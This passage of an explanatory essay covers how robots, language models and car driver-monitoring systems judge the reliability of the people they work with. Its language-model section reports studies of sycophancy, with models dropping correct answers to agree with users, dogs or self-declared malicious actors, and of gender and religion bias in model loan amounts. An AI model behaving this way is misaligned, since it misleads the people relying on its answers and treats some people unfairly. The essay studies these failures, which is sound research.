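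- Written summaries interrupted the game twice and appeared again at the end, explaining how the person's actions had affected trust and how trust had affected the robot.
- Occasional charts gave a similar summary, with explanations when the participant pointed at them.

The table gives average results. "No clear difference" means that the result did not differ significantly from the basic version.

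| Version | Person's trust in the robot (of 5) | Person's satisfaction (of 5) | Robot's competence score for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust not mentioned | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Chat explanations | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live bar chart only | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.80 |
| Live charts, explained | 4.24 | 4.31 | No clear difference |
| Written summaries | 4.09 | 4.51 | No clear difference |
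| Occasional charts, explained | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four versions with explanations raised people's trust and satisfaction, while the bar chart alone did not clearly raise either. But the five versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that the bar chart was worse than the explanations. Only about 20 people used each version. A different student had developed each version, and the versions varied in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing, pictures and wording.

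It is also unclear whether participants valued learning how far RescueBot trusted them or just hearing its reasons, because Centeio Jorge and colleagues did not include a version in which the robot explained something else, such as its choice of route. Higher trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little before. The researchers measured how much people trusted RescueBot, but not whether that trust matched what it could do.

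The robot calculated the competence score itself, so the increase from 0.66 to about 0.80 could mean that people got better at rescuing victims, or that they learned to do more of what raised the score, such as announcing every search. The researchers suggest that some participants may have used the robot's messages as a guide to how to behave. They found no reliable differences in how often people communicated, how much they worked jointly with the robot or how often they accepted its suggestions.

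The participants were unusual too. The researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 96 of the 120 were aged 18 to 24. Eighty-nine had a background related to computer science. Computer science students may enjoy seeing how a robot calculates its trust in them more than a nurse or a foundry inspector would.

The most serious gap is that the experiment hardly tested distrust. RescueBot's trust in people was high in every version, so participants mostly received favourable judgements of themselves. The researchers describe a harder case in their introduction, in which an artificial co-pilot decides that its human partner is not competent to fly in fog and calls for help. If the pilot disagrees, an honest explanation might be useful, insulting or both. The researchers consider it ethically problematic to hide such a judgement but recognise that expressing it could damage the collaboration.

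An inspector who learned that the software had given them a low score would have more to lose than a student in a game, because a manager might also see it. The inspector might look more carefully, argue with the software or avoid castings that could lower their score. The RescueBot results don't show which of these would happen, because hardly anyone in that game had a low score to react to.

### Giving people the tasks they prefer

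A machine can also ask people what they are willing to do instead of inferring it. Centeio Jorge used another rescue game in her 2026 dissertation to test whether robots should divide the work according to people's answers. Seventy-two people took part in person and had to bring victims to a safe zone in a fixed order. Half of the areas were under water, where the participant's figure moved slowly and a safety device beeped the whole time. Participants were also told to imagine that they disliked going into the water and wanted to spend as little time there as possible.

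After a practice round, participants rated their willingness to work in different places from 1 to 6. The average ratings were 5.8 for dry ground, 3.8 for water, 5.7 for nearby areas and 5.0 for distant ones. Participants then played one mission with each of two robots. One robot always divided the areas the same way, which gave the person some of the water. The other gave the person the areas they had rated highest. Half of the participants could change the plan before the mission, as long as they and the robot kept the same number of areas.

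People preferred plans based on their own ratings. Participants who could make changes made an average of 0.4 changes to these plans, compared with 1.2 to the fixed plan. Among the 64 participants who had rated some tasks higher than others, 56 percent preferred to work again with the robot that had used their ratings, and 25 percent preferred the other robot. The rest chose both or did not know.

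This preference did not affect trust, as the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show.

| | Plan based on ratings | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, plan could be changed | 5.04 | 4.82 |
| Trust, plan could not be changed | 5.03 | 5.06 |
| Team fluency, plan could be changed | 5.18 | 4.90 |
| Team fluency, plan could not be changed | 4.74 | 4.83 |

Team fluency is how smoothly people felt they and the robot worked together. None of the differences was statistically significant. People may have trusted the two robots about equally because both completed their part of every mission.

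Being able to change the plan made more difference to performance. Participants who could change it finished about 19 seconds sooner, in missions limited to five minutes. Centeio Jorge connects this with earlier research in which people performed better when they shared decisions with a robot. Another possible explanation is that people who had considered changing the plan remembered it better.

The experiment is better evidence about preferences than about willingness in the sense used for artificial trust. A willingness belief is supposed to predict whether someone will do a task. Every team finished every mission, and people mostly kept to their assigned areas with both robots. Participants who disliked the water went in anyway when the plan required it. A robot that took their low ratings to mean they would refuse would have been wrong.

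Knowing what people prefer may still be useful over a longer period. Participants rated the importance of a robot considering their willingness at 3.4 out of 7 for a single mission, and at 4.1 for up to five missions a week over a year. When they ranked what a robot should aim for, most put achieving all the goals first, speed second and their own willingness third. Of those who explained what might change their ranking, twenty-one said willingness should count for less when a task is critical, or more when it is not, and one thought the opposite.

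These answers concern imaginary situations, but they suggest a rule for the foundry. If a batch of brake castings has to leave tonight, the software should send each casting to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly. Over a year of ordinary shifts, it should also avoid giving the same inspector all the tedious castings, because the inspector might judge them accurately for months before becoming bored and careless or leaving for another job.

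### Handing over tools with care

In all these games, the people and their teammates were figures on a screen. In *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Rahman (2025) used a real robot arm that helped people assemble a part of a car's interior. He first studied what people do when they distrust the robot. Thirty-two people each handed it a screwdriver three times while sensors measured their hand movements and grip. He computed their trust in the robot from its performance and its faults.

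When computed trust was low, people moved their hand more slowly, gripped the screwdriver harder and held their arm at an angle to the robot's. This braced position reduces the force of an accidental collision. People also behaved this way the first time they handed the robot something, before it had made any mistakes.

Rahman then gave the robot a similar response to unreliable people. It computed its trust in the person from their performance and faults at the current step and the one before:

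trust = a × performance now + b × performance before + c × fault score now + d × fault score before

The formula also has a term for random error, and a higher fault score means fewer mistakes. Suppose that a, b, c and d are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A steady worker with a performance of 0.9 and a perfect fault score of 1 has a trust value of 0.94. If a mistake lowers performance to 0.5 and the fault score to 0, trust falls to 0.48. It rises to 0.76 after one step at the original scores and returns to 0.94 after another. The mistake then no longer affects the robot's trust, which is reasonable if the worker was briefly distracted but not if they make the same mistake every ten minutes.

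When the robot's trust in the person was high, it handed over the tool in line with the person's hand, at 70 percent of its maximum speed. At medium trust, it slowed to 60 percent and partly braced its arm. At low trust, it slowed to 40 percent and braced fully. According to Rahman, these handovers were safer and more often successful than handovers that always followed the high-trust pattern. The assembly work was also more efficient, and people trusted the robot more.

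This is a good use of low trust, because the robot still gives the person the tool, only more carefully. But Rahman compared a robot that was sometimes careful with one that never was, which does not show that the trust estimate was necessary. A robot that always moved slowly with a braced arm might have been just as safe. Evidence that the estimate helps would have to show that the adaptive robot saves time over the always-careful one without causing more collisions.

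A screen also displayed the robot's trust as a figure while people worked with it, whichever kind of handover the robot used, so the display alone cannot explain the improvement. The figure may, however, have made more sense to people when the robot's movements changed with it.

### What a ten-minute game can show

Short games are good for finding mistakes in the design of a trust score. One such experiment showed that scoring people by relative success penalises those who help everyone equally, and that counting give-ups against integrity is fair only if nobody ever gets stuck. Short games can also measure immediate reactions, such as whether people change a plan they dislike. Testing these things with real firefighters or foundry workers would be slower and might put somebody at risk.

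These experiments are much less informative about honesty, because people gain so little by cheating. In the supermarket game, a liar earned points that nobody could spend and risked embarrassment in front of the experimenter. A foundry inspector who skips castings to meet a quota earns real money and may be alone on a night shift. People rarely lied in the game, but that is no reason to expect lies to be rare in the foundry. With so few lies to study, the researchers also could not learn what dishonest behaviour looks like, which a machine would need to know to detect it.

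Ten minutes is also too short for many of the things that change a person's reliability, such as becoming bored with a job, resenting a score or learning over several weeks how to manipulate it. Some participants in the supermarket game said they did not see the agents as teammates, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues think the short task may have contributed to this. The dissertation suggests that future research use less urgent work over a longer period, such as cooking with the same robot every day for a year.

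Longer experiments would still need a way to check the machine's estimates. One of the propositions Centeio Jorge defended with her dissertation is that "there is no ground truth for human behaviour models". This seems right for benevolence, since nobody can look up how kind a person really is, but more specific estimates can be checked. The foundry can mix castings with known cracks into an inspector's ordinary work and compare the results with the software's belief about the inspector's competence. To check the willingness belief, it can have the software predict at the start of a shift how many castings the inspector will pass without examining them, then compare the prediction with a recording of the shift.

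## How language models weigh what their users say

The robot in the Delft rescue game kept a score for each person's competence and willingness. A language model usually keeps no such score, so researchers have to infer how far it trusts people from how it responds to what they say. A simple test is to ask the model a question, have someone contradict its answer, and see whether it changes that answer.

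Whether a language model should change its answer when a user disagrees depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose a model estimates from a photograph that a casting has a 70 percent chance of being cracked, but the inspector says it is sound. If the inspector's error rate is 5 percent, the chance of a crack falls to about 11 percent, and the model should change its answer. If the error rate is 40 percent, the chance falls only to about 61 percent, and the model should keep its answer. A model that changes its answer in both cases shows *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. A stubborn model that never changes its answer is no better, because it also ignores how reliable the inspector is.

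Sycophancy seems to come at least partly from training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites research led by Mrinank Sharma, first published in 2023, which found that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with the user, as do the programs that developers train to imitate those ratings. A developer who trains a model to earn high ratings is then rewarding it for agreeing. This explains why models agree too much, but it doesn't show whether they agree more with people who know more.

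### How models change their answers after advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions about the latitude of cities. The model first chose between two latitudes. The researchers then told it that another language model had answered the same question, stated that model's accuracy as between 50 and 100 percent, and asked for a final choice. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the model being tested could see its own first answer.

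The experiment measures whether the answer changed and how confident the model was. The researchers calculated confidence from the scores the model assigns to each possible answer, instead of asking the model how sure it was.

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. After the adviser disagreed with its first answer, the model changed that answer 85 percent of the time when it could not see it, but only 39 percent of the time when it could. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model.

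Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with those of an ideal reasoner, who updates exactly as the rules of probability require. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its first answer. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when it could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
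|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually switched its answer when an adviser with 50 percent accuracy disagreed, unless its confidence in that answer was quite high, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. It switched more often as the adviser's accuracy rose, so it was sensitive to reliability, but it reacted far too strongly to disagreement.

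On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement changed it 1.095 times as much. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of an answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence instead falls 2.58 times as far, as Gemma's did on average, it drops to about 37 percent and the model switches answers.

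Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy alone cannot explain this overreaction to disagreement, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. They found the same overreaction in GPT-4o, but a small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. The models are now old, and the advice came from another model rather than the user.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. The sentence named a source, such as the user, a friend of the user, a professor or a textbook. They then counted how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

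The models followed apparently credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. The models also followed an independent source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed acquaintance.

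Shapira and colleagues told models in some cases that the user would read the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about as much influence either way. If the models only aimed to please the user, the claim should have had less influence when the user could not see the answer. A separate task showed that the models could tell who would see their answers and act on that information. So on factual questions, what looks like flattery may largely be a tendency to move towards whatever the prompt asserts. The researchers did not find consistent evidence that excessive praise of a user's work, or excessive support for a user's moral views, has the same cause.

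These results show that the models respond to reliability in the right direction, but not whether they respond by the right amount. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the size of this response in much smaller models. They added a sentence to each question saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct, then ran the question hundreds of times to see how much the sentence changed the probability of that answer. One model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition," and overall the friend and the dog had almost as much influence as the professor.

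In another test, Guo and colleagues gave two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, a source with a stated accuracy. Each question had four options, so a source that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than guessing, and an ideal reasoner would ignore it. A source that is right 5 percent of the time is evidence against the answer it gives. If the model first gave an answer a 40 percent chance, support from that source should lower the chance to about 10 percent, while support from a source that is right 95 percent of the time should raise it to about 97 percent.

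The odds of the suggested answer should therefore be 361 times higher with the better source than with the worse one. On average, they were about 4.3 times higher for Qwen and 1.5 times higher for Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was zero. They moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information if it was explicit. But they did not work out that a recommendation from someone who is always wrong counts against an answer.

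In a test by Guo and colleagues, language models moved slightly towards suggestions even when these came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Suggestions from a dog had a much larger effect, so the warning reduced the influence but did not remove it. The researchers could not afford to repeat the test on large models, which may do better.

Their work also suggests how training could produce this behaviour. They trained a tiny artificial model on made-up questions and rewarded it equally for following hints from an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. Similarly, if human raters reward agreement whether or not the user is right, training could teach a model to agree with users who know nothing about the subject. The experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not that it explains why Qwen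 or Gemma trusted the dog.

### Does it help to claim expertise?

In conversation, people rarely state their accuracy rate and are more likely to say that they are an expert or a beginner. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varied whether users presented themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced, and measured how often models agreed with their wrong opinions. The stated level changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percent for any model. In the same research, models agreed with wrong opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average, so they often agreed with self-described beginners too.

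Other results conflict with this. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models followed misleading endorsements more often when the endorser had more expertise, and the professors in the two experiments above had more influence than the friends. This may be because Wang and colleagues varied what users said about themselves, while the professors were people other than the user. A model might reasonably discount users' claims about their own skill, since anyone can make them. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and differences between the models or the questions could also explain the results.

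For the foundry, the best evidence would come from giving a model each user's record of right and wrong verdicts and checking whether it defers more to users with better records. The experiments with stated accuracy come closest, but they always give the accuracy of an independent source or another model, not of the user. A model might treat the user differently, because the user also gives it instructions.

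### Less sycophancy can mean more stubbornness

A low rate of agreement can be a misleading measure of quality. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, the model had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and the suggestions on those questions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, while Sonnet adopted 98 percent.

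Each model must have made many mistakes. Out of 100 suggestions from users, 50 were correct. Sonnet adopted 78, so at least 28 of those were wrong. Out of 100 suggestions from trustworthy sources, Opus adopted 27, so it ignored at least 23 correct ones. Opus was harder to mislead than Sonnet, but also harder to correct. If the aim is to follow reliable sources more than unreliable ones, Sonnet did better, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the two compared with 6 for Opus.

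Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also make models less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues gave models instructions that warned them only about deferring to users. The models deferred to users less, but they also followed trustworthy sources less often, and the two reductions were closely related. In two small open models, the researchers also searched for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to sycophancy, and set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. This suggests that sycophancy and the ability to accept correct suggestions depend partly on the same weights, at least in these two models.

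An ideal rule would consider both the source of the advice and how well the model would do without it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that advice of the same quality could help a model on questions where it was weak and harm it where it was strong. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the nine models they analysed. The deferral rule for the castings likewise depended on how sure the software was without help.

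If developers have to choose a single rule, never consulting a source can reduce accuracy more than always consulting it. For one kind of source that is 80 percent reliable, Kawada and Kellis calculated that always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with the best possible rule, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

### Deciding when to check a partner's work

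A model that works with people must also decide when to check their work. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 simulated scenarios with an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model made three decisions, such as whether to hand over a task, check the result or help the partner, and saw some of what happened before making the next one. Because the researchers wrote the rules and set all the penalties, they could calculate the best choice at every step. The models made their choices in text, which is closer to behaviour than a stated rating, but no real partner took part.

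The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the right choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B did so in fewer than 60 percent of them. These results are much better than the small models' trust in dogs would suggest. The scenarios gave the models far more information than they would have about a new colleague, including the rules that determined the partner's performance.

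The models' mistakes were mostly in how they acted on the evidence. In one scenario, a model chose a contract for a partner who had just succeeded or failed. The best choice was to keep the basic contract after a success and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they bought too much in both cases.

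The models also tested too often. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to test neither of two partners, but Gemini ran a test in 26 of these and Sonnet in 29. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which corrected some errors but introduced others. So even a language model with an accurate estimate of the inspector might not use it well.

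### How models rate people

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked models to judge people from short descriptions, rather than respond to claims or choose actions as in the studies above. The five scenarios involved a senior manager, a friend seeking a business loan, a friend raising money for a charity, a trip guide and a babysitter. Within each scenario, the descriptions differed only in the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, each either high or low, and in their age, gender and religion.

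The model first commented on the person, then gave a figure, such as the size of the loan or the number of hours it would leave a child with the babysitter, and then filled in a questionnaire about the person's competence, benevolence and integrity. The researchers ran this 43,200 times with five models in each scenario, and gave about 1,000 people the same tasks. The models stated ratings and amounts but did not act on them, and the person they judged was never the user.

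In most scenarios, both models and people gave better ratings to people with more competence and integrity, but the models followed the descriptions much more mechanically. In the loan scenario, the three qualities and the personal details together explained 54 percent of the variation in GPT-5's loan amounts but only 4 percent in people's. People also tended to rate a person as good or bad overall, while the models separated the three qualities more clearly. The models' ratings therefore fit the textbook theory of trust better, but this may be because the models have learned how the textbook words go together.

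Age, gender and religion had little effect on how most models judged managers and babysitters, but a large effect on loan amounts. The table shows how they changed the suggested loan, in dollars, for people the model had rated equally on the three qualities.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man instead of woman | +5,400 | +2,700 | +7,300 | +1,900 | +7,700 |
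| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +23,200 | +16,600 | +34,700 | +10,800 | +14,500 |
| Jewish instead of Christian | No clear difference | +1,700 | +13,900 | +2,600 | +13,100 |
| Muslim instead of Christian | −6,200 | −5,000 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An extra point of competence on a five-point scale raised the amount GPT-5 lent by about $16,500, and being 60 instead of 20 raised it by more. One could defend some effect of age, because older people have had more time to gain experience and savings. It is much harder to defend lending a man $5,400 more than a woman with the same ratings, or a Muslim $6,200 less than a Christian.

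The models were clearly biased in this test, but Lerman and Dover's conclusion that they were more biased than people is less well supported than it looks. Only about 200 people did the loan task, and their answers varied so much that the researchers could not have detected a bias of a few thousand dollars. Those answers favoured women by an estimated $4,300 or so, which is as large as some of the models' biases but could easily be due to chance. People may therefore also have biases that this sample was too small to show.

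If a language model at the foundry sets a new inspector's starting score from a personnel file, it might give a 20-year-old woman a lower score than a 60-year-old man with the same qualifications. A sensible precaution is to leave age, gender and religion out of the file and keep every new inspector at the same score until there are verdicts to count.

### Whose instructions count

Besides judging whether a statement is true, a language model has to decide whose instructions to follow. The first is a question of *reliability* and the second of *authority*, and one person can have either without the other. For example, a foundry manager may have the authority to ship a batch but be unable to recognise a crack, and a visiting metallurgist who is right about every casting may have no authority to stop the line.

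A model that confuses evidence with instructions can be easy to manipulate. Guo and colleagues read the reasoning behind some answers to the "malicious actor" and found that the models sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction. But a statement of what somebody thinks is only evidence, and it is weak evidence if that person wants to mislead the model.

Developers' written rules assign authority mainly by role. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, except for some models built for specialised uses. Anthropic's summary of the document names three "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with its models, and the people who use those products. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, sets out a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules first, developers' instructions second,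 and users' instructions third.

A language model can identify someone's role much more easily than it can judge their reliability. It can usually tell from the format of the conversation whether a message comes from the company that built the app or from the person typing, without estimating anyone's skill or honesty. But knowing someone's role is little help in judging whether they are right. For example, a developer may be wrong about a medical question that a user who is a professor of medicine could answer correctly.

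### A nurse asks about doses

Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse and asks for the maximum dose of a medicine. Under either document, she is a user. If she is using an app whose developer has told the model to discuss only billing, that instruction takes priority over her request under OpenAI's chain of command, whether or not she is a nurse. If the developer has not restricted the subject, her request counts as much as any other user's. Under Anthropic's summary, Claude should speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which is a reason to answer.

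The model cannot determine from these roles whether she is telling the truth. It cannot check her credentials, and somebody who wants to harm themselves or another person could type the same words. Everyone who sends the same message in the same setting gives the model the same evidence, so it cannot treat the honest ones better and is in effect choosing one policy for all of them.

Suppose 3 percent of the people who ask a model about drug doses mean harm, and answering an honest person does 1 unit of good. For a common painkiller, suppose answering someone who means harm does 5 units of harm, because the maximum dose is printed on the packet. The model should then answer as long as fewer than about 17 percent of those asking mean harm. For an injected opioid, suppose the harm is 100 units, which lowers the limit to about 1 percent. At 3 percent, the model should therefore answer the painkiller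 question but not the opioid one.

A user's claim to be a nurse can change these shares. Suppose 20 percent of honest people say they are nurses, but only 2 percent of those who mean harm do. Then about 0.3 percent of the people who make the claim mean harm, and the model can answer both questions. But if people learn that the claim gets the model to answer the opioid question, 80 percent of those who mean harm may start to make it, which would raise the share to 11 percent.

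| Who is asking | Share who mean harm | Painkiller | Opioid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who asks about doses | 3% | Answer | Withhold |
| People who say they are nurses, at first | 0.3% | Answer | Answer |
| People who say they are nurses, once others copy them | 11% | Answer | Withhold |
| Staff logged in to a hospital's system | 0.1% | Answer | Answer |

A model that judged each claim separately could go on believing a claim long after it had stopped being good evidence, whereas a policy takes into account how people will respond to it. The table also shows that the model often doesn't need to know who is asking, since the painkiller question gets an answer in every row. The hospital's login is better evidence than the user's own statement because it is harder to fake. A developer could also check identities or ages when people open an account.

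The policy is still unfair to the honest nurse who asks about the opioid from home, because she gets the answer that best suits everyone who sends the same message, taken as a group. The model can reduce this unfairness by explaining the general risks and referring her to the hospital's pharmacist, which helps her more than a flat refusal.

She may also make a claim that the model can check, such as that the maximum dose of the painkiller is twice the figure in the standard reference. Being a user gives her no authority over the facts, and even a real nurse can misremember a number. A sycophantic model would accept her figure, perhaps more readily because she said she was a nurse. A better model would give her the reference figure and ask where hers came from, since a specialist guideline for a particular group of patients would be a good reason to revise the answer.

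## Machines in use that judge the people who operate them

Many new cars have a camera that watches the driver's eyes and a program that estimates whether the driver is paying attention. Engineers call this driver monitoring, not trust, but the program is estimating whether a person can do a task at that moment, and the car sometimes acts on the estimate. Some aircraft and online services do something similar. Most of these systems check whether somebody is awake, is looking or belongs to a certain group. The castings software has to estimate how good an alert person's judgement is, which is harder.

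### Drowsy drivers

In the European Union, new cars, vans, buses and lorries that can go faster than 70 km/h must warn the driver when they detect drowsiness. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, sets out the detailed rules. The vehicle infers drowsiness mainly from how the person drives. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and drifts more within the lane.

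The rules use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The car must warn the driver at level 8, when staying awake takes some effort, and may do so at level 7. It takes no action beyond the warning. The driver can silence the warnings but cannot turn off the monitoring, and the warnings come back on the next time the car starts.

To get a drowsiness detection system approved, a manufacturer tests it on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The system passes if it detects more than 40 percent of drowsy episodes, averaged across participants. The European Commission says it chose a realistic standard because the technology was still immature and drowsiness affects people differently.

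The pass mark doesn't limit false alarms, although the regulation requires designers, in general terms, to minimise errors. Suppose a driver is drowsy on two of every 100 trips, and the car gives a warning on 40 percent of those trips and 5 percent of the others. It will give 0.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones per 100 trips, so about one warning in seven is correct, and the driver may well learn to ignore them all.

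### Distracted drivers

Distraction warnings became compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2023), later numbered 2023/2590. The warning systems usually rely on a camera, which the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/…* (2023) allow as long as the system does not identify the person.

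At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn drivers who look down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 49 metres before the warning, but one at 49 km/h can travel about 82. Depending on the car, drivers can switch off the warnings, the whole system, or whichever of the two they choose. Whatever they switch off comes back on at the next start.

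Before approving a car, testers have a driver stare at points such as a knee, the glove box and the central screen. They count only missed warnings, and a point fails only if the system gives no warning in the original test and in two repeats. The test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer allows them. Manufacturers must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers, within limits they declare.

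The rules do not require a warning for someone who looks at the scenery through a side window, or who faces the road while thinking about something else. The European Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 and is considering repeated short glances and mental distraction. The existing rules are also spreading beyond Europe. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has adopted a version of them as UN Regulation 183, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

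### Cars that act on the estimate

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, rewards manufacturers for going further than the law requires. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives a car more points if it changes how it behaves when the driver is distracted or impaired.

| Driver's state | What the car detects | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away of 3 to 4 seconds | Warns, and reacts earlier to hazards |
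| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds in any 30 | Warns, and reacts earlier to hazards |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | Warns urgently, and reacts earlier or helps to steer and control speed |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | Same as for microsleep |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning | Slows down and brings itself to a safe stop |

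"Earlier" means that the collision warning or automatic braking starts at least 0.2 seconds sooner than it would for an attentive driver, or about 4.4 metres sooner at 80 km/h. The lane-keeping system also has to be ready for a distracted driver, but can stay in the background for an attentive one. With the same obstacle ahead, the car leaves more of the decision to a driver who is likely to handle it, which resembles the deference rule for the castings.

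Drivers cannot manually restore the normal settings while the car judges them to be distracted or impaired. A distracted driver can look back at the road, and the car may return to normal two seconds after it judges that the distraction has ended. If the driver was drowsy, the changed settings can last for the rest of the journey. An unresponsive driver can end the emergency stop by responding. Switching off the monitoring must also take more than one quick push of a button.

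Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024), an earlier draft, listed minimum detection rates. For full points, a car had to detect 90 percent of long looks away from the road when the driver turned their head towards something unrelated to driving, but only 60 percent of drowsiness and 50 percent of sleep. The current protocol tells manufacturers to report their detection rates but lists no minimums.

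Euro NCAP also checks for false alarms, which the EU's spot checks do not. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has a test driver drive the car on public roads and record every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert when the driver is looking at the road. If the false alarms are a serious problem, Euro NCAP can withhold the points. This gives manufacturers a reason not to annoy drivers with false alarms, though the procedure doesn't set a maximum number.

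### What drivers report

The most detailed evidence about false alarms comes from a survey of 3,475 Subaru owners in the United States. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) conducted it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and reported the results in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*. DriverFocus uses a camera to detect distraction and drowsiness, and sounds an alarm when it detects either.

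Among drivers who used the system, 97 percent had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37 percent had received a drowsiness alert. Of those who had received a drowsiness alert, 12 percent said they got one when they were about to fall asleep, but 81 percent said they got one when they were not drowsy.

Some of the distraction alerts that drivers reported as false were probably correct. Asked what they had been doing at the time, 37 percent of drivers mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system is meant to detect. Another 52 percent said they had been changing lanes. Subaru's system gives no distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so some of these drivers may have forgotten to signal.

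Only 9 percent thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have, but a driver who looks down for too long and hears no alert may never realise it. 19 percent believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash, but they could not know what would have happened without it. To find out whether the system prevents crashes, researchers would have to compare the crash records of similar cars with and without it.

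The survey probably makes the system look more popular than it is. Only 1.7 percent of the owners Subaru invited completed it, and most of them were men over 60. Cox and colleagues found that 87 percent kept the system on during most or all trips, and that 4 percent had switched it off in their personal settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* reports that 32 percent of drivers turn off attention or drowsiness monitoring. The two figures are for different cars and may not count the same thing, since a driver may silence a warning once without rejecting the system for good.

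Quality also seems to vary between cars. *Your attention please* describes how the magazine What Car? tested the monitors in six new models. The driver first tried to watch the road for a ten-mile lap, so that any distraction alert would be false, and then repeated the lap while doing distracting things. According to What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025*, the Mazda CX-80 gave no false alerts on the first lap. One lap is too short to measure an error rate, but the result shows that frequent false alarms are not inevitable.

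Drivers also adapt to what the machine measures. In one of the studies described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla for a month. At that time, Autopilot judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A person can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message, so a driver who was not watching the road could still pass the check. A camera that tracks where drivers look is harder to get around, but it doesn't measure what they notice.

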